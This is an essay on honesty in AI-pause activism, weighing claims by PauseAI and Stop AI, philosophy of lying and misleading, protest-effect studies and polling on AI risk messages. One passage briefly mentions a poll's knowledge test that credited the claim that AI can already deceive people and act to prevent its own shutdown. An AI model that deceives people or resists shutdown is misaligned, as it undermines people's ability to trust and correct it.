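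Events have supported her prediction about the military. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported in October that OpenAI seemed to be moving into defence contracts. The OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal Raises Military AI Ethics* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the company had agreed to deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified networks. But most readers would have taken the description as an account of what OpenAI was doing in February 2024, and it remains a poor account of that despite these later events.

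Lack of space does not explain the omission either. Verdict fitted the cybersecurity work and the remaining ban on weapons into two sentences. Elmore had room for a paragraph about people who find meaning in their jobs. In other communications she had even mentioned the ban, asking how anyone could know that the next change would not allow weapons too. She could have written:

> OpenAI says the work is on cybersecurity, and it still bans weapons. The next change could drop that ban too.

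These twenty words include the missing facts and make her argument about the foot in the door, which the original left readers to guess.

### How strict should the standard be?

Samin wants activists to follow strict rules against misleading people, even when they calculate that breaking the rules would do good. He distrusts such calculations and compares them to the reasoning behind the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor. People's calculations tend to favour the results they badly want, and an activist who expects human extinction can use that expectation to justify almost anything.

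A critic in an online discussion of PauseAI gave another argument for strictness. Careful reasoning tends to help whichever side is right, the critic wrote, while slogans and stirring stories help whichever side is better at using them. By this argument, a movement that might be mistaken should prefer methods that would expose its mistakes. A PauseAI activist replied that no successful campaign had ever run on nuanced policy arguments and that there might not be much time left. He thought an emotional and "epistemically questionable" mass movement demanding pandemic preparation before Covid would probably have been very helpful.

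His reply shows that campaigns need emotion, but an emotional appeal doesn't have to be inaccurate. A father who says at a rally that he is afraid for his children moves people without misinforming anyone. The activist partly accepted this, since he also thought PauseAI's leaders could stay honest and still have broad appeal.

But the strictest version of the rule is impossible to follow, because any short message will give somebody a false idea. Elmore complained that Samin seemed to hold her responsible for every wrong conclusion a reader might draw. Activists can only be expected to prevent the misunderstandings that a reasonable reader is likely to have, such as the one about weapons.

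Other critics object to the format itself. One wrote on the EA movement's forum that short slogans and profile-name emojis cannot convey the nuance that AI policy needs. He thought the campaign to persuade people to donate part of their income was better advocacy, because its advocates often admit how much they are asking. He had also objected to the phrase "doom is the default", asking whether an outcome must be 90%, 70% or 50% likely to count as the default. A speaker can use the phrase to mean 90% in front of a crowd, then say it means only 50% when a critic asks.

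Someone who runs an advocacy group replied that advocacy always loses information, because the public has less time for a subject than experts do. He worried more about simplification inside a movement, where leaders often hold careful views but organisers pass on a simpler form to newcomers, who can end up with a rigid dogma. PauseAI's Core Positions carry this risk, since every spokesperson learns the short version and only some will read the longer document.

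PauseAI's written rules offer little guidance on accuracy. On its values page, the group defines honesty as members being free to say what they believe and not "sugarcoat" the message. This addresses activists who understate their fears, but not those who overstate the evidence. The group also warns members there that "the perfect is the enemy of the good". In its eight-clause code of conduct for protesters, PauseAI asks people to avoid derogatory remarks and anything that could damage the movement's reputation, but does not ask them to check that what they say is true.

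In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership because of attacks on people's character, rather than inaccuracy. In the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, two participants proposed better rules. One argued that people should respond to an unfair attack on someone's character by demanding accuracy, just as they should if an activist exaggerated the risks of present AI systems. The other suggested that organisations should publish only observations they can verify, such as a company's promise and its later reversal, and let individuals draw conclusions about motives. Under the second rule, Elmore could have reported the change to OpenAI's policy and left the question of trust to her readers.

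### Are the silent researchers worse?

Some activists think that people in AI safety who lecture them about honesty should examine their own honesty first. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Gabe and Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, describe researchers who privately believe that all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly support milder measures, because they fear that nobody would take them seriously otherwise. The essay's main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company sets conditions for training more powerful models. Leahy and Gabe say that because these researchers hide their views, people have often told the two of them that they are a minority voice.

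Suppose that 60 out of 100 safety researchers privately favour a halt, but only 10 say so in public and the other 50 speak only about scaling policies. A legislator who listens to all of them will conclude that a tenth of the field wants a halt, even though none of the 50 has said anything false. Researchers do leave out their views in this way, which makes expert opinion look less favourable to the activists than it is.

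Leahy and Gabe write that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the person intends. A reader argued in the most popular reply that this may be misleading but is not what people mean by a lie. Campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest either. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20 when it comes up.

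Their definition also applies to activists. If Samin's account of his warning is right, readers of Elmore's description would predictably think of weapons, so by this definition she lied, even if she meant no harm. Most people would find that too harsh. The definition is then too harsh on the researchers as well, although a researcher who dodges a direct question about whether AI development should stop has less excuse than an organiser who was rushing to fix a press release.

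The charge is half right in the case of Paul Christiano, whom the essay accuses of the "loudest silence". He had already publicly estimated a 10–20% chance of a deadly AI takeover, so he was not hiding his fear. But listeners could not tell from that estimate whether he wanted development to stop.

### Lying and misleading

Philosophers have examined whether misleading someone is better than lying to them. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul holds that a liar says something she believes to be false when people expect her to tell the truth. Someone who misleads says something true in order to give a false impression. In one of Saul's examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. The doctor saw him well the day before, but knows that he has since died. If the doctor answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", he misleads her without lying.

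Saul accepts that lying and misleading are different, but argues that misleading is usually no better morally. She imagines a man who cooks with peanut oil for a guest with a peanut allergy, hoping to kill her. When she asks about the food, he truthfully says that he put no peanuts in it. Nobody would think better of him for avoiding a lie. According to Samin, Elmore told him before the protest that she would not say anything technically false. If Saul is right, that commitment is too weak, because an activist could keep it and still mislead people.

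Jonathan Webber, another philosopher, disagrees with Saul because he thinks lying does more damage to trust once it is discovered. People who discover a lie can no longer trust anything the speaker says, while people who discover they were misled can still rely on her literal words and need only be wary of what she implies. This is a good reason for a journalist to treat the two differently, since he can quote an activist's exact words. It is less relevant to a passer-by who glances at a placard and remembers only a general impression.

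Both philosophers are mainly concerned with people who mislead on purpose. Someone can also mislead by accident, as a commenter called Jason, who seems to be a lawyer, pointed out to Samin. Jason thought the protest description was significantly misleading but declined to call it deceptive, because that would be a judgement about Elmore's intent. Carelessness is a lesser fault than deceit, but it leaves readers with the same false belief, so an activist who learns of the error still has to correct it.

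### Choosing the messages that work

A speaker can also choose which of her true beliefs to mention. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now runs an AI education company, objects to this. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI. According to Ng, a large study by a British group found that warnings about extinction had mostly failed, while messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and worries about jobs and children moved people to act. He now asks whether a group has a consistent position or is "promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment".

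Elmore's protest looks like an example, since a group founded to pause AI led with the Pentagon. One person who stayed away said that if people joined a protest for a pause, organisers might use their attendance as evidence of support for an unrelated cause.

Ng does not name the British group. On its values page, PauseAI openly invites people who worry about extinction, cyber attacks or democracy to unite behind one demand, which is a partial reply on behalf of the wider movement. The PauseAI activist in the earlier discussion went further and described how to build such a coalition honestly. He would tell people that he cares mostly about existential risk but wants to work with artists who have lost work to AI.

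This is a good answer if activists follow it. Activists can honestly have several reasons for a pause and start with the one that interests their audience, as a doctor does when she tells one patient that smoking causes cancer and another that it is expensive. It is dishonest to give a reason they do not believe, or to hide their main reason because it is unpopular. A group that tests only how well its messages work has no way to notice when one is false, though the testing itself does not make claims false.

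The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the same temptation in a 1989 magazine interview. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had to include all their doubts. But they also wanted to prevent a disaster, and for that they needed broad support, which meant getting into the news with frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. He said each of them had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

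Critics of climate science often quoted the passage without its last sentence, which made Schneider seem to recommend lying. He later advised scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to support short statements with articles and books that give the caveats. PauseAI follows the same pattern, with ten short positions and a longer document.

The weakness of his account is the word "balance", which suggests that a speaker may trade some honesty for enough influence. Her audience cannot see how much honesty she has given up, so once they learn that she makes such trades, they have to discount everything she says. Backup documents do not solve this, because most people never open them. For example, Remmelt Ellen's warning about Stop AI's figures was in a forum post that few readers of the press release can have seen.

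In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Stephen John questioned whether complete openness informs people. He argued that the public has mistaken ideas about how science works, so seeing everything can lead people to false conclusions. In 2009, for example, someone published more than a thousand stolen emails between climate scientists. Many readers mistook the ordinary grumbling and shop talk in them for evidence of fraud, and so understood the science less well than before. Official inquiries found no fraud.

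A campaigner could truthfully tell a crowd that only 655 of the 2,778 participants in the AI Impacts survey answered the 100-year question, but most listeners would wrongly conclude that the rest had refused. Unless the campaigner has time to explain how the organisers assigned the questions, leaving the number out gives listeners a more accurate picture.

But John's argument is dangerous when people with a cause use it, because they can easily mistake inconvenient facts for confusing ones. Elmore said she had left out the details of the Pentagon work partly because she thought it would be confusing to add that this particular contract might be good, but the omission caused the confusion. John was also writing about scientists, whose colleagues check their work, whereas many activists publish without any such check. His argument justifies leaving out a fact only if including it would make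 listeners understand the matter less well.

### A test for slogans

These arguments suggest that, before printing a flyer, an activist could ask whether a listener who later learned the omitted facts would feel deceived. Jason applied this test to the protest description and concluded that someone who knew nothing about AI safety would feel misled and would probably stop listening to the group. Samin's similar rule was that people should become more likely to join a protest as they learn more about its subject.

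People differ in how easily they feel deceived, so activists should imagine an undecided listener rather than a loyal supporter or an OpenAI employee. To do this in practice, Jason suggested that activists look for a true, fair, one-sentence reply from their opponents that would leave some reasonable readers feeling misled by the activists' claim. For the protest, that reply would be "We are helping with cybersecurity, and our ban on weapons still stands."

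The second question is whether the omissions always favour the speaker. Every slogan leaves out nearly everything, so one favourable omission means little, but a pattern means more. If each omission were as likely to hurt a group's case as to help it, the chance that ten omissions would all help it is 1 in 1,024. PauseAI's inaccuracies do not all favour it. It left the median out of its 14% sentence, but it also misquoted "extremely bad" as the milder "very bad".

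An advocate may still choose facts that support her case, as a barrister does, because everyone knows whose side she is on. A one-sided selection of facts is therefore a reason to check each claim with the first question, but does not prove dishonesty by itself.

| Claim | What it leaves out | Would an undecided listener feel deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Most worried experts are less certain | Not by a book title, but possibly by a placard |
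| "Hundreds of scientists are warning that this could cause the end of humanity" | Many other researchers think it very unlikely | Probably not |
| AI researchers estimate "a 1 in 6 chance" of extinction | The typical answer was much lower, and extinction was only part of the question | Probably |
| "Stop AI, or we're all gonna die!" | The argument below it shows only that nobody can guarantee safety | Probably, if they read on |

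The title "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" is easier to defend as honest than its certainty might suggest. Readers expect a book's title to state its thesis, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe theirs almost literally. The book makes the same claim and gives reasons for it. Readers may find Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, as several reviewers did, but the title doesn't mislead them about what the two believe.

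The same words are more of a problem on the placard of a protester who puts the risk at 40%. She might defend them as hyperbole, which Saul's definition of lying excludes. But hyperbole works only when listeners know that the speaker doesn't mean it literally, as when someone waiting for lunch says he is starving. Some activists do mean this slogan literally, so a passer-by cannot tell that she doesn't.

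Whether "experts warn" is honest depends on the words around it. In the description of Elmore's protest, PauseAI wrote that "hundreds of scientists" were warning that AI "could" end humanity. A listener who learned that other scientists disagree would probably not feel misled, because the wording does not suggest that all scientists agree or that extinction is likely. The next sentence is worse. In it, PauseAI wrote that this danger "is why" more than 33,000 people had signed the 2023 pause letter, although some well-known signers, such as Gary Marcus, did not expect extinction. PauseAI could have fixed that sentence by deleting "This is why."

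On the volunteering website Idealist, PauseAI US cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers to support its claim of "a 1 in 6 chance" that superintelligent AI beyond anyone's control will cause human extinction. The figure apparently comes from the 2023 survey, where the mean answer to the general question was 16.2%. That question didn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, and it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was 5%, meaning that at least half of those who answered said 5% or less. A reader who thought thousands of researchers agreed on one in six would have good reason to feel misled.

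The group Stop AI put "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" in the headline of its July 2025 press release. In the text, the group argues that no experiment can prove superhuman AI safe forever, which supports only the weaker claim that we might all die. The group could have written "Stop AI, or we could all die", which has the same number of words and would be just as easy to chant.

The first half of the slogan, "Stop AI," is more accurate. The group eventually wants a limit on training that would outlaw most neural networks in practical use, so the literal reading is closer to the truth than what most listeners would assume, which is that "Stop AI" means stopping the most dangerous systems.

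### Do the critics meet the same standard?

In an online discussion of PauseAI's faults, one critic wrote that the group mainly held protests where people called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei "evil". When asked for evidence, he linked to a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck", and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were "reckless". Another participant pointed out that nobody in the video called anyone evil. The critic agreed that he might have misremembered, but maintained that he was "at the very least directionally correct".

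"Reckless" describes someone's behaviour, and a protester can defend the word by pointing to what a company has done, while "evil" condemns the person. A reader who had pictured activists shouting "evil" and then watched the video would feel misled. The mistake also made the activists look worse, so the claim fails both questions. Activists could use the critic's defence just as easily, because the protest description was also directionally correct in that OpenAI had started working with the Pentagon. The critic still deserves credit for conceding the point in public, as Elmore does for correcting hers.

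A critic blamed PauseAI for a protest in which people interrupted a talk and called the head of an EA organisation a murderer. The critic apologised and deleted the passage after a friend said the protesters had come from Stop AI. Elmore complained that Stop AI had more or less stolen PauseAI's name. PauseAI and PauseAI US are even easier to confuse, and da Rui and Fournes began an essay about PauseAI with a note that it did not concern PauseAI US. Critics could avoid a lot of unfairness by checking which group they are writing about.

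Some criticism can't be tested. A participant in the first discussion compared AI policy to professional football and PauseAI's volunteers to beginners who get in the team's way. An activist replied that the professionals weren't trying to score. The answer was "That's just completely false," followed by "Sorry I can't say more." Secrecy in policy work may be justified, but a claimed success that nobody will describe should carry no weight with readers.

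Jason advised Samin to replace "deceptive" with "misleading" in his headline, since deception requires someone who intends it. Samin kept the word. He first explained that he was accusing the community as a whole, not Elmore personally, though he could not rule out that she had known readers would misunderstand. He later came to think it more likely that she had known, so he named her in the text and changed the title to accuse "an EA" of using deceptive messaging.

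The post does not establish that Elmore set out to trick people, though someone who sees only that title will conclude that she did. Samin calls the original mistake honest, and part of his evidence about her intentions is private messages, which he offered to show to anyone who asked. Elmore told him that he was doing to her what he accused her of doing to OpenAI. If he had taken Jason's advice, he could have kept his whole complaint about the description and dropped only the claim about her motives, which readers could not check.

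## Do inaccurate claims damage the campaign for a pause?

Many critics object to exaggeration on principle, but most of them also predict that people who discover an inaccurate claim will trust the activists less, and that the campaign will therefore lose more support than the claim won. They expect the distrust to extend to other people who warn about AI, including researchers who never made the claim.

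Whether an inaccurate claim damages the campaign depends on how many people find out it is inaccurate. Suppose an exaggerated leaflet wins over 30 more people in every 1,000 than an accurate one would. If 50 of the 1,000 later learn about the exaggeration and half of those turn against the campaign, it still gains five supporters overall. But if the readers are legislators' aides, 400 of them check the claim, and half of those turn against the campaign, it loses 200 people and gains only 30. The same leaflet could therefore help the campaign with the public and seriously harm it with officials.

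The effects on the public, officials and researchers would have to be measured in different ways. An experiment could measure the effect on the public by showing people an exaggerated claim, correcting it and asking how much they trust the group that made it. For officials, their staff would be a better source, since they could say whether they had stopped meeting a group after catching an error. Researchers' refusals to join a campaign or sign its letters are also evidence, especially when they give a reason. Each study would also have to cover other people who warn about AI, to find out whether the damage spreads to them.

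### What the protest studies measured

1a3orn, who found PauseAI's page on AI risks exaggerated, suggested that the group's carelessness about truth could backfire. Michael Dickens, who donated to PauseAI US in 2024, replied that many observational studies and about four natural experiments link nonviolent protest to the results protesters wanted. He thought the research would show protests backfiring, which it doesn't, if something as minor as hard-to-defend claims on a website could make them backfire.

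Dickens reviewed this research in *Do protests work*. A natural experiment uses a chance event in place of random assignment. Unexpected rain keeps some people from protesting, so researchers compare counties where it rained on the day of the protests with counties that stayed dry. If the dry counties later vote differently, the protests probably caused the difference. As a check, researchers repeat the comparison using rain on other dates, which should not predict how counties vote.

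| Protests | Estimated effect where the weather favoured protest | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share 1.55 points higher | Neighbouring counties share weather, so the margin of error may be too small |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates 2.48 points higher | Rain alone did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a mix of weather measures |
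| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable attitudes to environmental protection 0.9 points higher years later | Chance could explain the overall result, though the effect on people under 20 was clearer |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share 2.7 points higher | Rain before the protests predicted votes too |
| Violent protests of the 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters 5.56 points lower | Concerns violence, which PauseAI rejects |

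Dickens set aside the Black Lives Matter study because six of its nine checks on other periods also found apparently significant effects. He combined the other three nonviolent cases, treating Earth Day attitudes as votes, and got an average gain of 1.59 percentage points. Researchers may not publish studies that find no effect, so he then added three hypothetical studies of that kind. This lowered the average to 0.80 points and made the evidence borderline. He still sees a 90% probability that protests work in certain contexts.

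These designs can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because rain affects how many people march but not whether their claims are true. They would also miss any loss of credibility that affected the whole country. If a false claim on national television lowered a movement's support by two points in every county, the difference between wet and dry counties would stay the same. The studies measured votes and public attitudes, so they could not detect whether officials had stopped returning campaigners' calls.

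Dickens's argument counts against the strongest form of the prediction, that inaccuracy ruins a movement's standing with voters. All of these movements made errors. In the summer of 2009, for example, many Tea Party supporters repeated the false claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels", and the movement still gained votes, though it might have gained more without the claim.

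It is unclear how well these results apply to AI. Dickens notes that all the protests were large, nationwide and American, and that their aims can't have been far outside accepted politics. A more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. Since polls show broad support for slowing AI, this caution applies less to PauseAI than to Stop AI, which wants to destroy existing models. A march of a few hundred people may also be too small to have a measurable effect.

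The wider literature is weaker than the studies Dickens selected. A critic in the discussion of *Protest movements* objects to surveys of the British public taken before and after major protests, because people may give the answers they think the interviewer wants. A comparison group does not solve this if the protest changes which answers people think are wanted.

### People who refuse to join

1a3orn answered that he wasn't trying to settle what protests achieve. He said people might understandably stay away because they disagreed with Dickens's reading of the studies, thought dubious claims violated a commitment to truth whatever their effects, or instinctively disliked being associated with people who make such claims. He thought PauseAI's claims would provoke these reactions in many people.

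His answer also weakens Dickens's argument about effects, although he did not present it that way. When a safety researcher stays away on principle, the campaign loses a signature, a speaker and someone who could have checked its figures, and a study of county votes would not detect that loss. The critics have their best evidence about safety researchers, since Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK had publicly asked Stop AI not to tie itself to its 99% figure. But the evidence is a set of individual statements, and nobody has counted how many researchers stay away for this reason. One participant in another forum discussion reported the opposite effect, saying he knew several talented researchers who had started working on alignment because of PauseAI.

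In that discussion, a critic asked one of the protest organisers whether she had run polls or studied bystanders' reactions before dismissing the fear of a backlash. She replied that there was no great dataset and nobody would ever establish causation by experiment, but she was confident in her model of social change. She was right that nobody can rerun a historical movement, but testing how people react to a flyer is much easier.

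Another activist suggested doing so informally, by handing out flyers in a busy place and taking notes. In his experience, between a quarter and a half of passers-by were open to the idea of existential risk, and people who thought social change was impossible resisted most. If he is right, disbelief in the activists' figures is not their main problem on the street. But people who stop to talk to a campaigner are probably friendlier than those who walk past.

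### Experiments in other fields

Psychologists have tested several related questions, mostly about climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, the dire ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful one reduced it. In a second experiment, with 45 volunteers, dire messages also made people more sceptical when the researchers had first primed them to think of the world as just.

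These samples are small. Both versions of the article contained the same scientific facts, so the experiments tested the effect of a more frightening message, not a less accurate one. An accurate warning about extinction is still dire, so if the effect applies to AI, pause activists would not remove it by citing a median instead of a mean, but they might by explaining how a pause could work.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether people trust a figure less when told how uncertain it is. They ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range hardly reduced trust in the number or its source. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust a little more.

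This result probably carries over to survey figures, and it suggests that PauseAI could give both the mean and the median without losing much trust. It is less relevant to a forecast of human extinction, because the experiments concerned measurable facts such as unemployment. They also tested only whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, not how people judge a source caught hiding it.

Exaggerating agreement among experts may gain activists less than they expect. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), a study of 1,104 people, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their support for action rose much less. A later study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries found that such a message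 corrected perceptions of what scientists think but did not directly increase support for public action.

Both experiments used a real consensus, so they can't show what happens when a campaigner claims a consensus that doesn't exist and a sceptic responds by citing a dissenting expert such as Yann LeCun.

### Does the damage spread?

The experiments closest to testing the second part of the prediction concern radical flanks, the more extreme groups within a movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two experiments in which 2,772 people were given descriptions of animal rights or climate groups. When one group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, because it looked reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without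 radical tactics did not have this effect.

By this logic, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI. But false statements are different, because someone who dislikes a blockade can still believe that AI is dangerous, while someone who discovers that a group has misreported a survey may begin to doubt the survey itself, which PauseAI and many safety researchers also rely on. The participants also read clear descriptions of two separate groups, whereas in real life even people who follow AI safety have confused Stop AI with PauseAI. A comparison can't help the moderate group if people think it is the radical one.

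Opponents can also spread distrust without finding an error. In 2026 The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* linked lawmakers, AI company employees and non-profits through their donations, former jobs and personal ties. It accused effective altruists of using the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation to gain influence. Correct survey figures would not have prevented this criticism. But the article shows how readily an opponent treats everyone who warns about AI as one network, so opponents could use one group's error against all of them.

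### What researchers have tested about AI messages

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

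The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result, but the third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

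This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about individual readers, but weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stories about extinction could still affect research funding or what regulators spend time on. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test credibility, since they never told participants that a headline was exaggerated.

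A message test in October 2025 suggests that extinction is a weak recruiting theme. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

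The method measures how strong each message is relative to the others, not how persuasive it is on its own, so even the lowest-scoring theme may persuade people. Each theme had three messages, so a single badly worded one can change the result. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, whose other messages scored about average. The test also took place before the events of 2026 made dangerous AI easier to imagine. Most importantly for this dispute, the test compared messages on different subjects, not accurate and inaccurate statements about the same subject.

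At the Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, the audience's reaction depended on what people already knew. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, co-written by the book's co-author Nate Soares, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

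This fits the idea that forceful claims work better on newcomers than on informed listeners, but two people are too few to show that the talk put experts off. Someone who has thought about a question for years also has less reason to change her answer after an hour. The survey had no control group. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have moved towards Soares's view out of politeness because he was the speaker.

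Polling on trust suggests why misquoting researchers could do harm. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities were among the most trusted groups. International bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also rated well, while a fifth of respondents trusted nobody. An activist who says "AI researchers believe" relies on the researchers' authority, and if the claim is wrong, some of the resulting distrust may fall on them.

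In the same poll, 79% of people who scored highly on a test of their knowledge of what AI can do considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This is weaker support for the activists than it seems, because the test gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who accepted the activists' description of AI therefore counted as better informed, so part of the correlation comes from how the test was scored.

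Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They would show one group PauseAI's sentence about a 14% average and another group a version that includes the 5% median. They would then tell half of each group about the median and what it means, and ask everyone how much they trust PauseAI and AI researchers, and whether they support a pause. Reliably detecting a drop in trust from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 people in each group compared, which is well within the size of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

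### Was the 2023 letter a false alarm?

Critics also predict that warnings that don't come true will damage the campaign. After the 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, companies built more powerful models anyway, and no catastrophe followed. They conclude that the letter now looks like an overreaction and that people have less reason to listen to the next warning.

False alarms can do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But a tornado warning gives a place and a time, so residents know within the hour whether it was wrong, and they may hear several in a year.

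The comparison with tornado warnings doesn't fit the 2023 letter, because six months was the length of the proposed pause, not a deadline for disaster. It fits Stop AI's suggestion that AGI might arrive in 2024 much better, because anyone could see on 1 January 2025 that AGI had not arrived. People are most likely to learn to ignore a group that keeps predicting dates.

Public support for slowing AI does not seem to have collapsed after the letter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports that about 60% of respondents backed the six-month pause in 2023. In an August 2023 poll listed by Public Citizen, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development. Two years later, just under two-thirds of adults in the Bryson Gillette poll supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. By autumn 2026, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping, according to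 a poll cited second-hand by the blogger thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, because "slowing or stopping" is easier to agree to than a full pause.

Gallup (2026) has asked a more consistent question, and its results fit the false-alarm argument better. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The fall could have happened because people lost interest in the warnings of 2023, or because they got used to chatbots and found them useful. The question covers every kind of harm, and in 2026 people had also become more pessimistic about jobs and less willing to trust businesses with AI, so fear of catastrophe may explain little of either the fall or the rise.

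The response to the summer's events is harder to reconcile with a large loss of credibility. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled after the Hugging Face incident, Formosa Deportiva reports, and then jumped far more after Coxon's warning. The pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, says AI's importance to voters rose as much in a week after Coxon resigned as in the whole year before.

Some officials also became more receptive. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that autumn about six came with questions to a meeting he had arranged with one representative. Representative Greg Casar became concerned about existential risk after reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book, despite the certainty that many reviewers disliked. However, lawmakers who had dismissed the book after a few pages would not have been at that meeting. The reviewers were also objecting to overconfidence, which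 is a different fault from misreporting a survey.

Sign-ups have the same limitation, since they count the people who joined but not those who decided against it. The surge also followed real events and a warning from inside Anthropic, so it shows only that any harm from the activists' earlier claims was too small to stop people from joining once the news became frightening enough. No poll can rule out that support would have grown faster if those claims had been more accurate.

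Future errors may also harm the campaign more than past ones have. Even after its rapid rise, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's polling, level with crime. Because few people cared about the subject, there was little reason to check a figure on PauseAI's website. If Congress seriously considers a pause, journalists and companies with billions of dollars at stake will check, and an error that once did the campaign no harm could come up in a hearing.
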